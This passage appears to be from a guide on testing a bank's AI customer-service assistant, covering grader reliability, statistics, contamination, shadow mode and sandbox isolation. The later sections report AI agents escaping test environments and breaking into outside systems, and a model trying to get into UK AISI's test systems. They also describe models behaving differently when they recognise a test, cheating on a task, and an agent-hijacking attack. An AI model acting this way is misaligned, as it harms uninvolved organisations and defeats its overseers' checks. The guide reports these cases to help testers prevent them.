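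Experts in a field with written rules can disagree just as much. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, the highest and lowest marks reviewers gave the same solution differed by 23.9 raw points on average. If the bank's supervisors disagree this much, the rubric or the refund policy is probably unclear. Whoever is responsible for the policy should settle the question before anybody scores the assistant on it.

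### Model judges and their errors

Grading 400 transcripts at ten minutes each takes one person about 67 hours, and the bank will want to repeat the test. Testers therefore often use a language model to grade the transcripts against the rubric. The evidence on how well this works is very mixed.

In *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), which describes a platform for analysing brain scans, a human audit confirmed 261 of 272 verdicts by model judges, with a kappa of 0.94. Agreement was much lower in *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), where a model judge and people scored a policy assistant for students on a scale from 0 to 2. For correctness, the judge gave an average of 1.44 and people gave 1.24, with a kappa of only 0.14. For how well the retrieved documents supported the answers, the averages were almost identical, at 1.67 and 1.63, but kappa was only 0.40, so a judge can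 get the average right while disagreeing with people about which answers are good.

Adding more judges helps less than one might hope, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined how three language models had marked 84 items that one automatic judge had confidently got wrong. The models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, against about 121 expected. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a proof passed only if all three model judges accepted it, and the result still differed from the human grade on 121 of 1,000 proofs.

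Some studies have reported that model judges beat people on disputed items, but He and colleagues showed how the comparison can mislead. Researchers usually measure the judge against the median of several human ratings but measure people against each other. This gives the judge an advantage, because the median is a steadier target than one person's rating. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other raters, the best judges from three earlier studies scored below the human baseline overall. Three newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did not consistently do better.

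The bank can measure its own judge's errors. It needs the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and its *specificity*, the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, gives the full comparison for one model judge:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
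| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge and the people agreed on 88.3% of the answers, a kappa of 0.74. The judge's sensitivity was 85% (61.2 / 72.0) and its specificity was 96.8% (27.1 / 28.0). It was stricter than the people, passing 62.1% of the answers while they passed 72.0%, so a report based on the judge alone would have understated the pass rate by about ten points.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that goes back to a 1978 paper on imperfect tests. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers the judge accepts, $q_1$ its sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity, the corrected accuracy is

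$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

With the legal figures, this gives (0.621 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.968 + 0.85 − 1), or 72%. The result has to be 72% because the error rates came from the same answers. The formula becomes useful when the bank measures the error rates on a small set that people have graded and applies them to a large set that only the judge has graded.

Suppose people grade 200 transcripts and find 100 correct and 100 incorrect. The judge accepts 95 of the correct ones and rejects 80 of the incorrect ones. It then passes 89% of 2,000 new transcripts. The corrected accuracy is (0.89 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 92%. Treating the judge as perfect would give a 95% confidence interval of 87.6% to 90.3%, which excludes the corrected figure. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend runs from 87.1% to 99.4%. It is so wide because people graded only 200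 transcripts, and having the judge grade another 10,000 would hardly narrow it.

The bank might get a narrower interval without the judge. If people graded 200 transcripts picked at random and passed 92% of them, the interval would be 87.4% to 95.0%. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge beats the same number of human grades used directly. With plenty of data, a judge that is right 95% of the time on both good and bad answers beats the human grades only if the system's true accuracy is between about 6% and 94%. For a judge that is right 90% of the time, the range shrinks to 17% to 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on a set of chatbot comparisons was good enough, although one was good enough on another benchmark. So for an assistant that is right more than nine times in ten, it may make sense to have people grade a random sample and use the judge to find likely failures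 among the rest.

The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both sets. In *BenGER*, the judge's marks for whether the result was correct correlated less closely with human marks on solutions written by language models (0.62) than on those written by humans (0.76). The bank should therefore calibrate its judge on the assistant's own transcripts rather than on old calls handled by employees. If the human grades are wrong, the measured error rates will also be wrong, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out.

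### How much a different set of cases would change the score

Even with perfect marking, a different set of 400 cases would have given a slightly different score. A *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty. If the bank repeated the test many times with new cases and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true accuracy.

The formula in most textbooks takes the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It fails for high scores on small test sets, and if the assistant gets everything right it gives an interval of zero width, as though no doubt remained. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations with 100 questions that these supposed 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Among the alternatives they recommend is the *Wilson interval*:

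$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the score, $n$ is the number of cases, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 372 correct out of 400, the interval is 90.1% to 95.1%. The whole interval lies above 90%, so the bank can say that the assistant meets the requirement.

That conclusion depends on 400 separate cases. Suppose that the testers in fact wrote 80 scenarios and put each one in five different ways. An assistant that misreads the refund policy for parking charges will probably fail several of the five versions, so they don't tell the bank as much as five unrelated cases would. The effective number of cases is

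$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of versions per scenario and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. The bank can estimate $\rho$ by looking at how often versions of the same scenario pass or fail together. With a correlation of 0.3, the 400 cases are worth 400 / 2.2, or about 182.

| Correlation between versions | Effective cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
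| 0 | 400 | 90.1% to 95.1% |
| 0.3 | 182 | 88.3% to 95.9% |
| 1 | 80 | 85.2% to 96.8% |

At a correlation of 0.3, the bank can no longer say that the assistant meets the 90% requirement, but it hasn't shown that the assistant falls short either. If the score stayed at 93%, about 170 scenarios in five versions each would be enough to show that the assistant meets the requirement.

*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) reports that when 15 tasks were run five times each, intervals computed as if all attempts were independent were typically about 1.5 times too narrow, much as in the bank's example. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test but raised it by only a tenth on another. The bank therefore has to measure the correlation instead of guessing it. The Wilson interval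 for 182 cases is also only an approximation. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, a Bayesian model of the groups was the only method that stayed accurate for small sets of related questions.

Some confusion about intervals comes from mixing up two kinds of accuracy. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which introduces a report from February 2026, separates *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the questions in a test, from *generalised accuracy*, performance on the wider population of similar questions. The bank wants to know generalised accuracy, which is less certain because the estimate also depends on which cases the testers happened to choose. Running the same cases repeatedly can measure benchmark accuracy almost exactly, but it doesn't show how the assistant would do on other calls. Even the generalised figure applies only to calls like those in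 the test, and no interval accounts for situations that nobody thought of.

Repeated runs help up to a point. In Miller's example, where questions cover every difficulty from impossible to trivial, running each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. After a few runs, adding new scenarios helps more than repeating the same ones. Miller also advises against lowering the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its output is, just to get steadier scores, since the bank would then be testing a different assistant from the one it plans to release.

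The same reasoning applies when the bank compares two versions of the assistant. Suppose the old version got 360 of 400 separate cases right and the new one got 372 of the same cases right. The new version corrected 20 of the old one's failures but failed 8 cases the old one had got right. Miller's method for paired results puts the improvement between about 0.4 and 5.6 points, so it is probably real. If each version had been tested on a different set of 400 cases, a three-point difference could easily be chance.

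### Rare failures and repeated runs

Some failures, such as reading out one customer's balance to another, are so serious that the bank wants none. If 300 separate trials produce no such failure, the true rate might still be above zero. A system that fails at rate $p$ gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives roughly $3/n$, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. With 300 clean trials, the bank can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. At 100,000 calls a month, that could still mean up to about 1,000 disclosures a month. To get the bound down to 0.1%, the bank needs about 3,000 clean trials, and a single failure among them would push the bound back above 0.1%.

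These trials also have to be independent, so 3,000 versions of 60 scenarios would not be enough. Testing alone is often too expensive for failures this serious, and the bank may prefer an account tool that can return only the records of the caller who has passed the identity check.

An average score also doesn't show whether the assistant is consistent. A score of 90% could mean that the assistant handles each case correctly 90% of the time, in which case the chance of five correct runs in a row is $0.9^5$, or 59%. It could also mean that the assistant always gets nine cases in ten right and always fails the tenth. Five runs in a row would then succeed on 90% of cases, and the engineers would have a short list of faults to fix.

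*τ-bench* introduced a measure for this called pass^k, the chance that all of $k$ runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If the bank runs a case $n$ times and $c$ runs succeed, the estimate for that case is

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For nine successes in ten runs and $k = 5$, this is 126 / 252, or 50%. The figure is easy to check, because five runs picked from the ten have an even chance of including the one that failed. It is lower than 59% because the bank doesn't know that the true rate is 90%, and raising an estimate to the fifth power gives a result that is too high on average. (An attacker who can keep calling benefits from the opposite measure, the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds.)

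Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times per task on customer-service and general-assistant tests. All the models were fairly inconsistent, even with the temperature set to zero where the provider allowed it. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning also affected the results, by amounts that varied considerably between models. Most models coped well when tools returned errors. In the customer-service test, wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind of violation. That test is similar enough to the bank's work that the bank should run every refund case several times and report the share of cases that pass every run.

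### Weighting the score and splitting it by user

The bank deliberately gave rare situations more than their share of test cases, so it has to undo this before it can predict how many real calls will go well. Suppose another test has 100 cases each of common, less common and rare situations:

| Situation | Share of calls | Correct | Failures per 100,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 97% | 2,700 |
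| Less common | 8% | 85% | 1,200 |
| Rare | 2% | 60% | 800 |

The plain average is 80.7%. Weighting each result by its share of calls gives 0.90 × 97% + 0.08 × 85% + 0.02 × 60%, or 95.3%. The weighted figure is the better estimate of the share of all calls that the assistant will handle correctly. The plain average mostly reflects how many rare cases the testers included and has little meaning outside the test, although the bank can use it to compare two versions of the assistant on the same cases.

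To decide whether the assistant should handle the rare situation at all, the executive needs its 60% accuracy there, with the interval of 50% to 69%, rather than either of these figures. She also needs some idea of what a failure costs. If a failure costs $15 of an employee's time in a common or less common situation and $500 in the rare one, the rare 2% of calls cause $400,000 of the $458,500 in monthly losses. She might accept the overall accuracy of 95.3% and still send every rare call to an employee.

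Fraud can also make the weights out of date. If the rare situation grows from 2% to 10% of calls and the common ones shrink by the same amount, the weighted score falls to 92.3% even though the assistant hasn't changed. Extra test cases narrow the interval for the situation they belong to, but they don't protect against this shift. Nearly all the sampling error in the weighted score comes from the 100 common cases.

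An assistant can also have a high overall score and still work badly for some people. Suppose that 40 of the original 400 cases come from callers who speak English as a second language. The assistant gets 32 of these right, or 80%, and 340 of the other 360, or 94.4%, so its overall score is still 93%. The interval for the smaller group is 65% to 90%, so these callers almost certainly get worse service, but 40 cases are too few to say how much worse. A bank that compares 20 groups should expect about one of the intervals to miss the true value by chance, and should collect more cases before acting on a surprising result.

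These cases should come from the people concerned. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese counterpart to *τ-bench*, criticises an earlier extension to five languages for relying mainly on machine translation, which produced unnatural conversations. If the bank just translated its English test calls into Spanish, it would measure how well the assistant handles translated English.

### Contaminated test data

All of this assumes that the assistant hasn't seen the answers. *Contamination* means that test cases are in a model's training data, so a high score may reflect memory instead of skill. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the problem has got sharply worse. It cites an audit of an agent that, in 23% of its attempts, stated test requirements that had been hidden from it. The agent's predecessor had never done so. When the researchers showed four publicly available models a few items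 from each of 20 benchmarks, some wrote out other items, including the questions, options and answers.

They propose recomputing the score with every leaked item marked wrong. If the bank found that 12 of its 372 correct cases had leaked, the score would fall to 360 out of 400, or 90%. This is harsh, because the assistant might have got some of the 12 right anyway, but it shows how much of the score depends on them. The method also relies on finding the leaks, and a model can have learned from an item without being able to recite it.

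Newly written questions are a better defence against contamination. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether three recent models could guess missing parts of test items that they shouldn't have been able to infer. The models succeeded much less often on newly written items than on existing benchmarks. Keeping the data off the internet also works for a while. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) uses a set of questions about annual reports that its creator kept private until publication, and warns that such a set may become partly contaminated within months.

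The bank's own test calls have never been public, so the main risk is a leak inside the organisation. Dong and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. The reference answers can end up among the documents that the system searches, for instance if a tester saves them in the same store as the refund policy, or developers can reuse records of earlier tests as training data. Engineers can also cause a leak more innocently, if they read the failures, adjust the assistant's instructions until those cases pass, and then report the new score on the same cases.

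NIST has started a programme that keeps test data away from developers. Its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (July 2026) describes a *sequestered* test environment. Data providers submit a private data set with a task, model providers submit models, and NIST runs the models on the data and publishes the scores with measures of their uncertainty. NIST can then test many models on the same data without their developers seeing it. It wants to expand the programme in four phases to hundreds of tests.

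AITE is still very small. It launched with results from a single model and three tests. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the tests as reading images from quantum-dot experiments (641 trials), checking images of variants in the human genome (10,000 trials) and spotting public-safety events in pictures (3,000 trials). None of them involves banking, and NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar results on new data and tasks. AITE also tests models on their own, but the bank has to test its whole assistant.

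But the bank can copy the principle. Somebody outside the project could keep 400 of the test cases, run them herself, and give the engineers only the total score and the kinds of failure. When the engineers need the details of a case to fix a fault, she would move that case to the ordinary test set and write a new one to replace it.

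## Running the scenarios with scripts, users and live data

There are several ways to test the scenario of the woman with the two parking charges. A script can send three fixed sentences, a supervisor can play her and pretend to be in a hurry, or a recruited customer can play her using a practice account. The assistant can also receive the words of a real caller with the same problem while an employee does the talking. Results can differ a lot between these methods, even though the scenario is the same.

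Scripts are the cheapest option. A program can send the same sentences to the assistant every night, so if a case passes on Monday and fails on Tuesday, the engineers know the caller didn't change. But a script can't react. If the assistant asks which card the caller used and the next line of the script is about the date, the conversation goes wrong through no fault of the assistant. A language model playing the caller can answer the question, as in *τ-bench*, but it can also make mistakes, such as forgetting a fact it was supposed to know, so testers have to check both sides of the transcript.

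### The ARIA pilot

NIST has tried several of these conditions side by side in its ARIA programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on the pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications, all of them text chatbots. The method is more interesting than the scores, which are weak evidence about current models because the red teaming took place in September and October 2024.

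The pilot had three scenarios, each a harmless stand-in for a more serious risk. In TV Spoilers, the chatbot has to discuss a series without revealing anything that happens after the episode the user has reached. This stands in for guarding private or dangerous information. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) explains that NIST won't run such tests on real personal data, but it can test whether a chatbot filters out facts about fictional characters. In Meal Planner, the chatbot has to suggest recipes that suit a person's diet and allergies, which stands in for the risk that a system serves some groups worse than others. In Pathfinder, it has to suggest travel plans, which stands in for the risk that a chatbot states falsehoods with confidence.

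Stand-ins are safe and reusable, but a result on one may not apply to the real risk. For example, a developer may have spent months training a model to withhold instructions for making weapons without thinking about spoilers. Testing is easier for the bank, because it can invent customers and check whether the assistant protects their balances.

In the pilot, NIST (2025) defined a guardrail as a requirement that states both what a chatbot may share and what it must withhold. A chatbot violates the guardrail if it releases prohibited content or withholds permitted content, so it can't get a perfect score by saying nothing. The bank's assistant, for example, would violate the guardrail by reading out a stranger's balance or by refusing to tell a caller her own.

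Every application went through three levels of testing. In *model testing*, it received a short script of three questions about the series *Friends*, five about a trip to Baltimore, or eight about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. In *red teaming*, people tried to make the chatbot reveal information it should hide or withhold information it should give. NIST's partner organised a public red-teaming event open to any adult living in the United States, and *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled. In *field testing*, people received a goal, such as planning a meal, chose the series, diet or destination themselves, and chatted until they felt they had what they needed. Afterwards they answered questions about the chatbot, including whether they would cook the meal or take the trip.

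*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how NIST scored three of the applications. Annotators labelled the dialogues, and red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires. NIST converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 10, with higher numbers meaning more risk, and combined them into a score for each level. The highest of the three level scores became the application's overall score.

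| Application | Scripts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Each application did worst under a different condition. A tester who used only the script would have thought that the travel planner had almost no problems and that the meal planner was much riskier than its users found it to be.

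Some of the difference comes from how NIST calculated the scores. Only the levels with human testers include questionnaires, and satisfied users can lower a score. But the pattern remains in scores based only on the annotators' labels, where the travel planner scored 0.72, 3.52 and 3.06 across the three levels, and the meal planner scored 6.30, 3.74 and 3.56.

The travel planner's 0.72 is also less reassuring than it looks because it averages five questions, three of which scored 0. On the question about guardrail violations, the application scored 3.00 under the script, not far below its 3.42 in field testing. A bank will get a similarly reassuring average if it combines a question about whether the assistant was polite with one about whether it paid the wrong person.

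Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the meal planner's bad result under the script. Users may have missed faults that annotators caught, the model may perform badly on single automated prompts, or the script may not resemble real use. The last seems quite likely, because several of the eight prompts begin like replies, for example with "Actually, this is what I meant", which makes little sense unless the chatbot has just misunderstood something. The script scores also come from very few dialogues, so one or two bad answers could have changed them a lot.

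These results don't show that the travel planner is a better product than the meal planner, because the two ran on different models and did different tasks. NIST warns that comparisons between the applications are not meaningful. The scores also came without a measure of uncertainty. To compare two models, NIST would have had to give both the same task, the same questions and enough testers.

The pilot also showed how hard it can be to recognise a violation. Seven annotators reviewed 508 dialogues and gave 741 answers on whether the chatbot had violated a guardrail. Of these, 185 were "yes", 445 were "no" and 111, or 15%, were "unable to determine". The share of violations would be 25% if none of the undecided answers were violations and 40% if all of them were. An annotator who hasn't seen a series, for example, may not know whether a plot detail is a spoiler. The bank can avoid many such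 cases by checking the account, but some will remain undecided, and it should report those rather than drop them.

Users and annotators also disagreed about the same applications. In field testing, the travel planner got a risk score of 1.67 from users' answers and 3.06 from annotators', and the meal planner got 2.03 and 3.56. The TV guide scored higher with users (5.00) than with annotators (3.58). The two groups answered different questions, so the size of these gaps doesn't mean much. But Schwartz and colleagues had planned to measure the gap between what a chatbot did and what its users thought it did, and the bank should measure it too.

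In September 2026, NIST followed the pilot with the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the parts of such an evaluation for others to use.

### Field testing with recruited callers

Suppose the bank recruits 60 customers and gives each an invented account with a problem in it. Their instructions should contain facts and a goal, such as "you parked once last week and think you paid twice". If the customers read out prepared sentences, the bank is only repeating a scripted test at greater expense.

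After the call, the bank asks each tester what happened to the money and checks the account. If 50 of the 60 testers think their problem is solved but the account shows the right outcome for only 43 of those 50, a satisfaction survey would wrongly count the other seven calls as successes.

According to *Reality Check* (2025), field tests are also less prone to contamination than benchmarks, because it is hard to anticipate what thousands of people will type. Sixty callers are less varied than thousands, but they will still describe a parking charge in ways no supervisor thought of.

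In field testing, the testers know the money isn't theirs, so they may give up sooner or persist longer than a real customer would. Rare situations will hardly ever come up by chance in 60 calls, so the bank has to assign them to some testers or look for them in a much larger number of real calls.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the assistant receives real calls but can't affect them. (Hospitals that try out software this way call it a silent trial.) At the bank, it might work like this:

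1. The bank confirms that its privacy rules and the callers' consent allow the test, and then sends the assistant a live transcript of each call that an employee is handling.
2. The assistant can look up real accounts, but the bank has replaced every tool that changes something with a dummy. When the assistant requests a refund, the dummy records the request and returns the usual confirmation.
3. The employee handles the call as always and can't see what the assistant proposes.
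4. After the call, a program compares the assistant's decision with the employee's. Where they differ, a reviewer decides which one was right without knowing who made it.
5. The testers sort the errors by situation and use the same calls to correct the operational profile.

The dummies in step 2 have to include any pretend refund in what the assistant sees afterwards. Otherwise, if the assistant "pays" a refund and checks the account again, it will see an unchanged balance and may conclude that the payment failed and repeat it. Lookups can also have effects, such as triggering a fraud alert or sending a security code to the customer's phone.

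The reviewer in step 4 matters because employees make mistakes. Suppose the employees and the assistant each get 5% of calls wrong, independently of each other. They will disagree on about 9.5% of calls, and the assistant will be right in half of those. A bank that treats the employee's decision as the reference answer would report the assistant's error rate as 9.5%, almost twice the true figure. The reviewer should also check a sample of the calls on which both agree, in case both misapplied the policy in the same way.

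Shadow mode's great advantage is that nobody has to invent the inputs. In Tuan and Sanyal's trial, real Vietnamese names revealed the misconfigured sanctions check.

When the assistant runs silently alongside an employee on live calls, the test can't show how callers would react to it, because they never hear what it says. For example, the employee might ask "Which car park was it?" where the assistant would have asked for the date. The test can't show whether the caller would have given the wrong date, become annoyed or asked for a human.

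This gets worse as the call goes on. If the assistant and the employee would do essentially the same thing at 90% of turns, the chance that they match for eight turns in a row is $0.9^8$, or 43%. In the other 57% of calls, the assistant is working from a conversation that it wouldn't have had. The testers can still score each turn given what the employee and the caller have said so far. That shows whether the assistant's next step is sensible, but not whether it could have brought the call to a good outcome by itself.

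Shadow mode is therefore much better suited to systems that make one decision about one record, such as checking a name against a list, than to ones that hold a conversation. The bank also can't use it to learn how fraudsters will behave once they know there is an assistant to fool, or whether the employees who take over difficult calls will start to trust the assistant too much.

To see how callers react to the assistant, the bank has to let them hear its replies. It could start by having an employee read and approve each reply first, so that the employee can still stop a bad refund. But tired employees tend to approve whatever they are shown, so the bank should count how often they let a mistake through. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports similar advice from OpenAI, which says organisations using AI in security work should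 begin with read-only scans and reviews of alerts, and only later allow a few automated actions.

### Isolating the test environment

Until then, the assistant shouldn't have access to anything real. For the bank, the most likely accident is that somebody copies the working passwords into the test settings, and a run of 300 test cases sends 300 refunds to actual customers. The test environment needs invented accounts, a dummy payment system, and passwords that work nowhere else. It should also block all outgoing connections except the few that the assistant needs.

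More capable agents can get around a weak barrier by themselves. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a case from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The models had no direct internet access, but they could use an internal service for installing software packages that was connected to the internet. They found previously unknown flaws in this service, used it to reach the internet and exchange messages, and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. They were mostly looking for solutions to the test.

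Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and disclosed it before anyone knew whose models were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes tens of thousands of automated actions over one weekend.

OpenAI's account shows that the barrier was only part of the problem. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the riskier some of their methods became. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, saw something similar when it accidentally gave a model an impossible task. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test systems. It did no damage, but it set off a security alert. The bank should make sure that every test case has a correct way to finish,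 and should accept "I can't do this, so I'm passing you to a colleague" when that is the correct response.

OpenAI had also switched off or left out protections that its customers get. It later measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during the same test, and found that adding the software and instructions used in ChatGPT cut the rate more than a hundredfold. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how ChatGPT behaves, but it shows that a test without the usual guardrails needs stronger isolation than the finished product.

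Finally, people missed the warnings. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents reach the internet without permission. The people who handled an outage of the package service in early July didn't know what this meant, and the tests resumed once they had rebuilt the service. OpenAI's automatic monitors, which scan a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, weren't running on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

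OpenAI has since separated its test environments more strictly and designed its network so that a single compromised service shouldn't be enough to get out. It tests these barriers continuously with simulated attacks. It requires all training and testing to be monitored when models at or above a certain capability use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the run if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also changing its training so that models get credit for recognising a broken task and stopping.

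Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the environment online, so the models did not have to break out of it. Anthropic had to search hundreds of millions of transcripts to be reasonably sure that there were no other cases as serious. Testers could have found the mistake beforehand by trying to open a public website from inside the test environment. This check takes about a minute and is worth doing before every run.

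UK AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, as was then its normal practice in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the task in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute has since stopped giving models internet access in these tests. Internet access makes a test more realistic, but the test can then affect people who haven't agreed to take part.

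### Models that recognise a test

Isolating a system during testing makes the environment more artificial and therefore easier to recognise as a test. Testers assume that the system will behave in real use as it did for them, but that assumption is weaker if the model can detect a test and behaves differently because of it.

Suppose the bank runs 1,000 test calls, and the assistant makes an improper payment in ten of them, or 1%. If the model detected that 950 of the calls were tests and behaved especially well in them, all ten payments could have come from the other 50. Its failure rate on calls it didn't detect as tests would then be 20%. The bank can't tell from the overall score whether this happened.

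In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) write that models often recognise a test, speculate about its purpose and occasionally change their behaviour in response. A model can also suspect a test and behave as usual, so testers need to know both how often it suspects one and how much the suspicion changes its behaviour.

Reading the transcripts is not enough to find out whether a model has recognised that it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified fewer evaluations (72%) but mentioned it more often (11%).

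Anthropic has instead tried examining the model's internal activity. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, signs of test awareness in that activity were connected to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that these figures don't show whether the choices got better or worse, or by how much, which is what the bank would most want to know.

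*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by another LessWrong author, peralice (2026), reports a small experiment that did find an effect. The task offered an obvious way to cheat, and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced the rate to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used a single task.

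Tests can also understate how well a model behaves in real use. Hsu and Arnesen at OpenAI studied long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose shifted its success rate substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose shifted the rate substantially in the opposite direction.

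These results are more consistent than they seem. Peralice added a line stating that this was a test and that it measured behaviour, from which a model could easily infer what the testers wanted. The model's behaviour seems to depend on that inference. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may continue despite a warning that it would have respected in real use.

For the bank, test recognition probably matters less for accuracy, because a model can't answer a refund question correctly just by recognizing a test. It matters more where the assistant could take a shortcut, such as skipping an identity check or claiming to have checked an account when it hasn't.

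The testers can start by removing obvious signs that this is a test. Invented customers shouldn't all be called Test User, have round balances, or own accounts with only three transactions. The bank can copy the statistical patterns of real accounts, take the opening words of test calls from recordings with the personal details changed, and make the dummy tools respond slowly now and then. It shouldn't expect to fool a good model completely. When UK AISI placed an agent in a closed environment and tried to hide where it was, the agent still named the institute and identified one of its operators.

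The effect is therefore worth measuring as well as trying to prevent. The testers can run the same cases three times: as they are, with a line saying that this is a test, and with a line saying what the test is for. If the results hardly change, recognition is less of a worry. They can also compare error rates, turn by turn, for situations that occur in both the test set and shadow mode. A large gap in either direction would mean that the test calls need more work. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI has begun to track this kind of gap directly.

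If the bank only rents access to the model, it can't inspect the model's internal activity, but it can ask the developer for results from such inspections. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to this internal activity because models don't always state their suspicions. Apollo has an interest in this as one of those evaluators, but the figures for Opus 4.6 support its argument.

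Bad behaviour in a test should count even if the model reasons that none of it is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated UK AISI's incident in simulation. They found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. If the bank's assistant pays a thief after reasoning in its log that the caller is probably a tester, the case is still a failure, because the assistant could reach the same conclusion about a real thief.

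## Testing guardrails together with security staff

If the bank's AI testers attack the assistant while its security staff separately check the servers and passwords, both teams can miss attacks that combine software flaws with manipulation of the AI. In July 2025, OpenAI worked with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government centre at NIST, on the security of ChatGPT Agent, which uses websites and software on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI found two software flaws and at first thought that nobody could exploit them because of other protections. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, and the attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer systems that the agent was using and impersonated the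 user on other websites. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Security staff who knew nothing about hijacking might have dismissed these flaws as harmless, and AI testers might never have looked for them. CAISI's team had specialists in both fields. The bank can form a similar team from its own departments, but the members first have to agree on what they are trying to break.

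### From a policy to a requirement

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for testing safeguards against misuse. The institute wrote them for developers of the most capable models, but the bank can use them with few changes.

The first step is to state what the safeguards must achieve. Suppose the bank's terms of use forbid customers from using the assistant to find out about other people's accounts. A tester can't do much with this rule, because it is about how customers should behave. UK AISI's method is to restate it as what the safeguards must prevent, and to specify who might attack and what the testers are assuming.

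| Part | What the bank writes down |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The safeguards must prevent callers from learning anything about an account unless they have passed the identity check for that account |
| Attacker | A fraudster who has a genuine account at the bank and passes the identity check for it |
| Access and skill | Can phone repeatedly, send in documents and get help from a language model; knows the victim's name and address; can't enter the bank's internal systems |
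| Aim | To learn about recent payments, and then phone the victim and pretend to be the bank |
| Assumptions | The identity check works, and no employee is helping |
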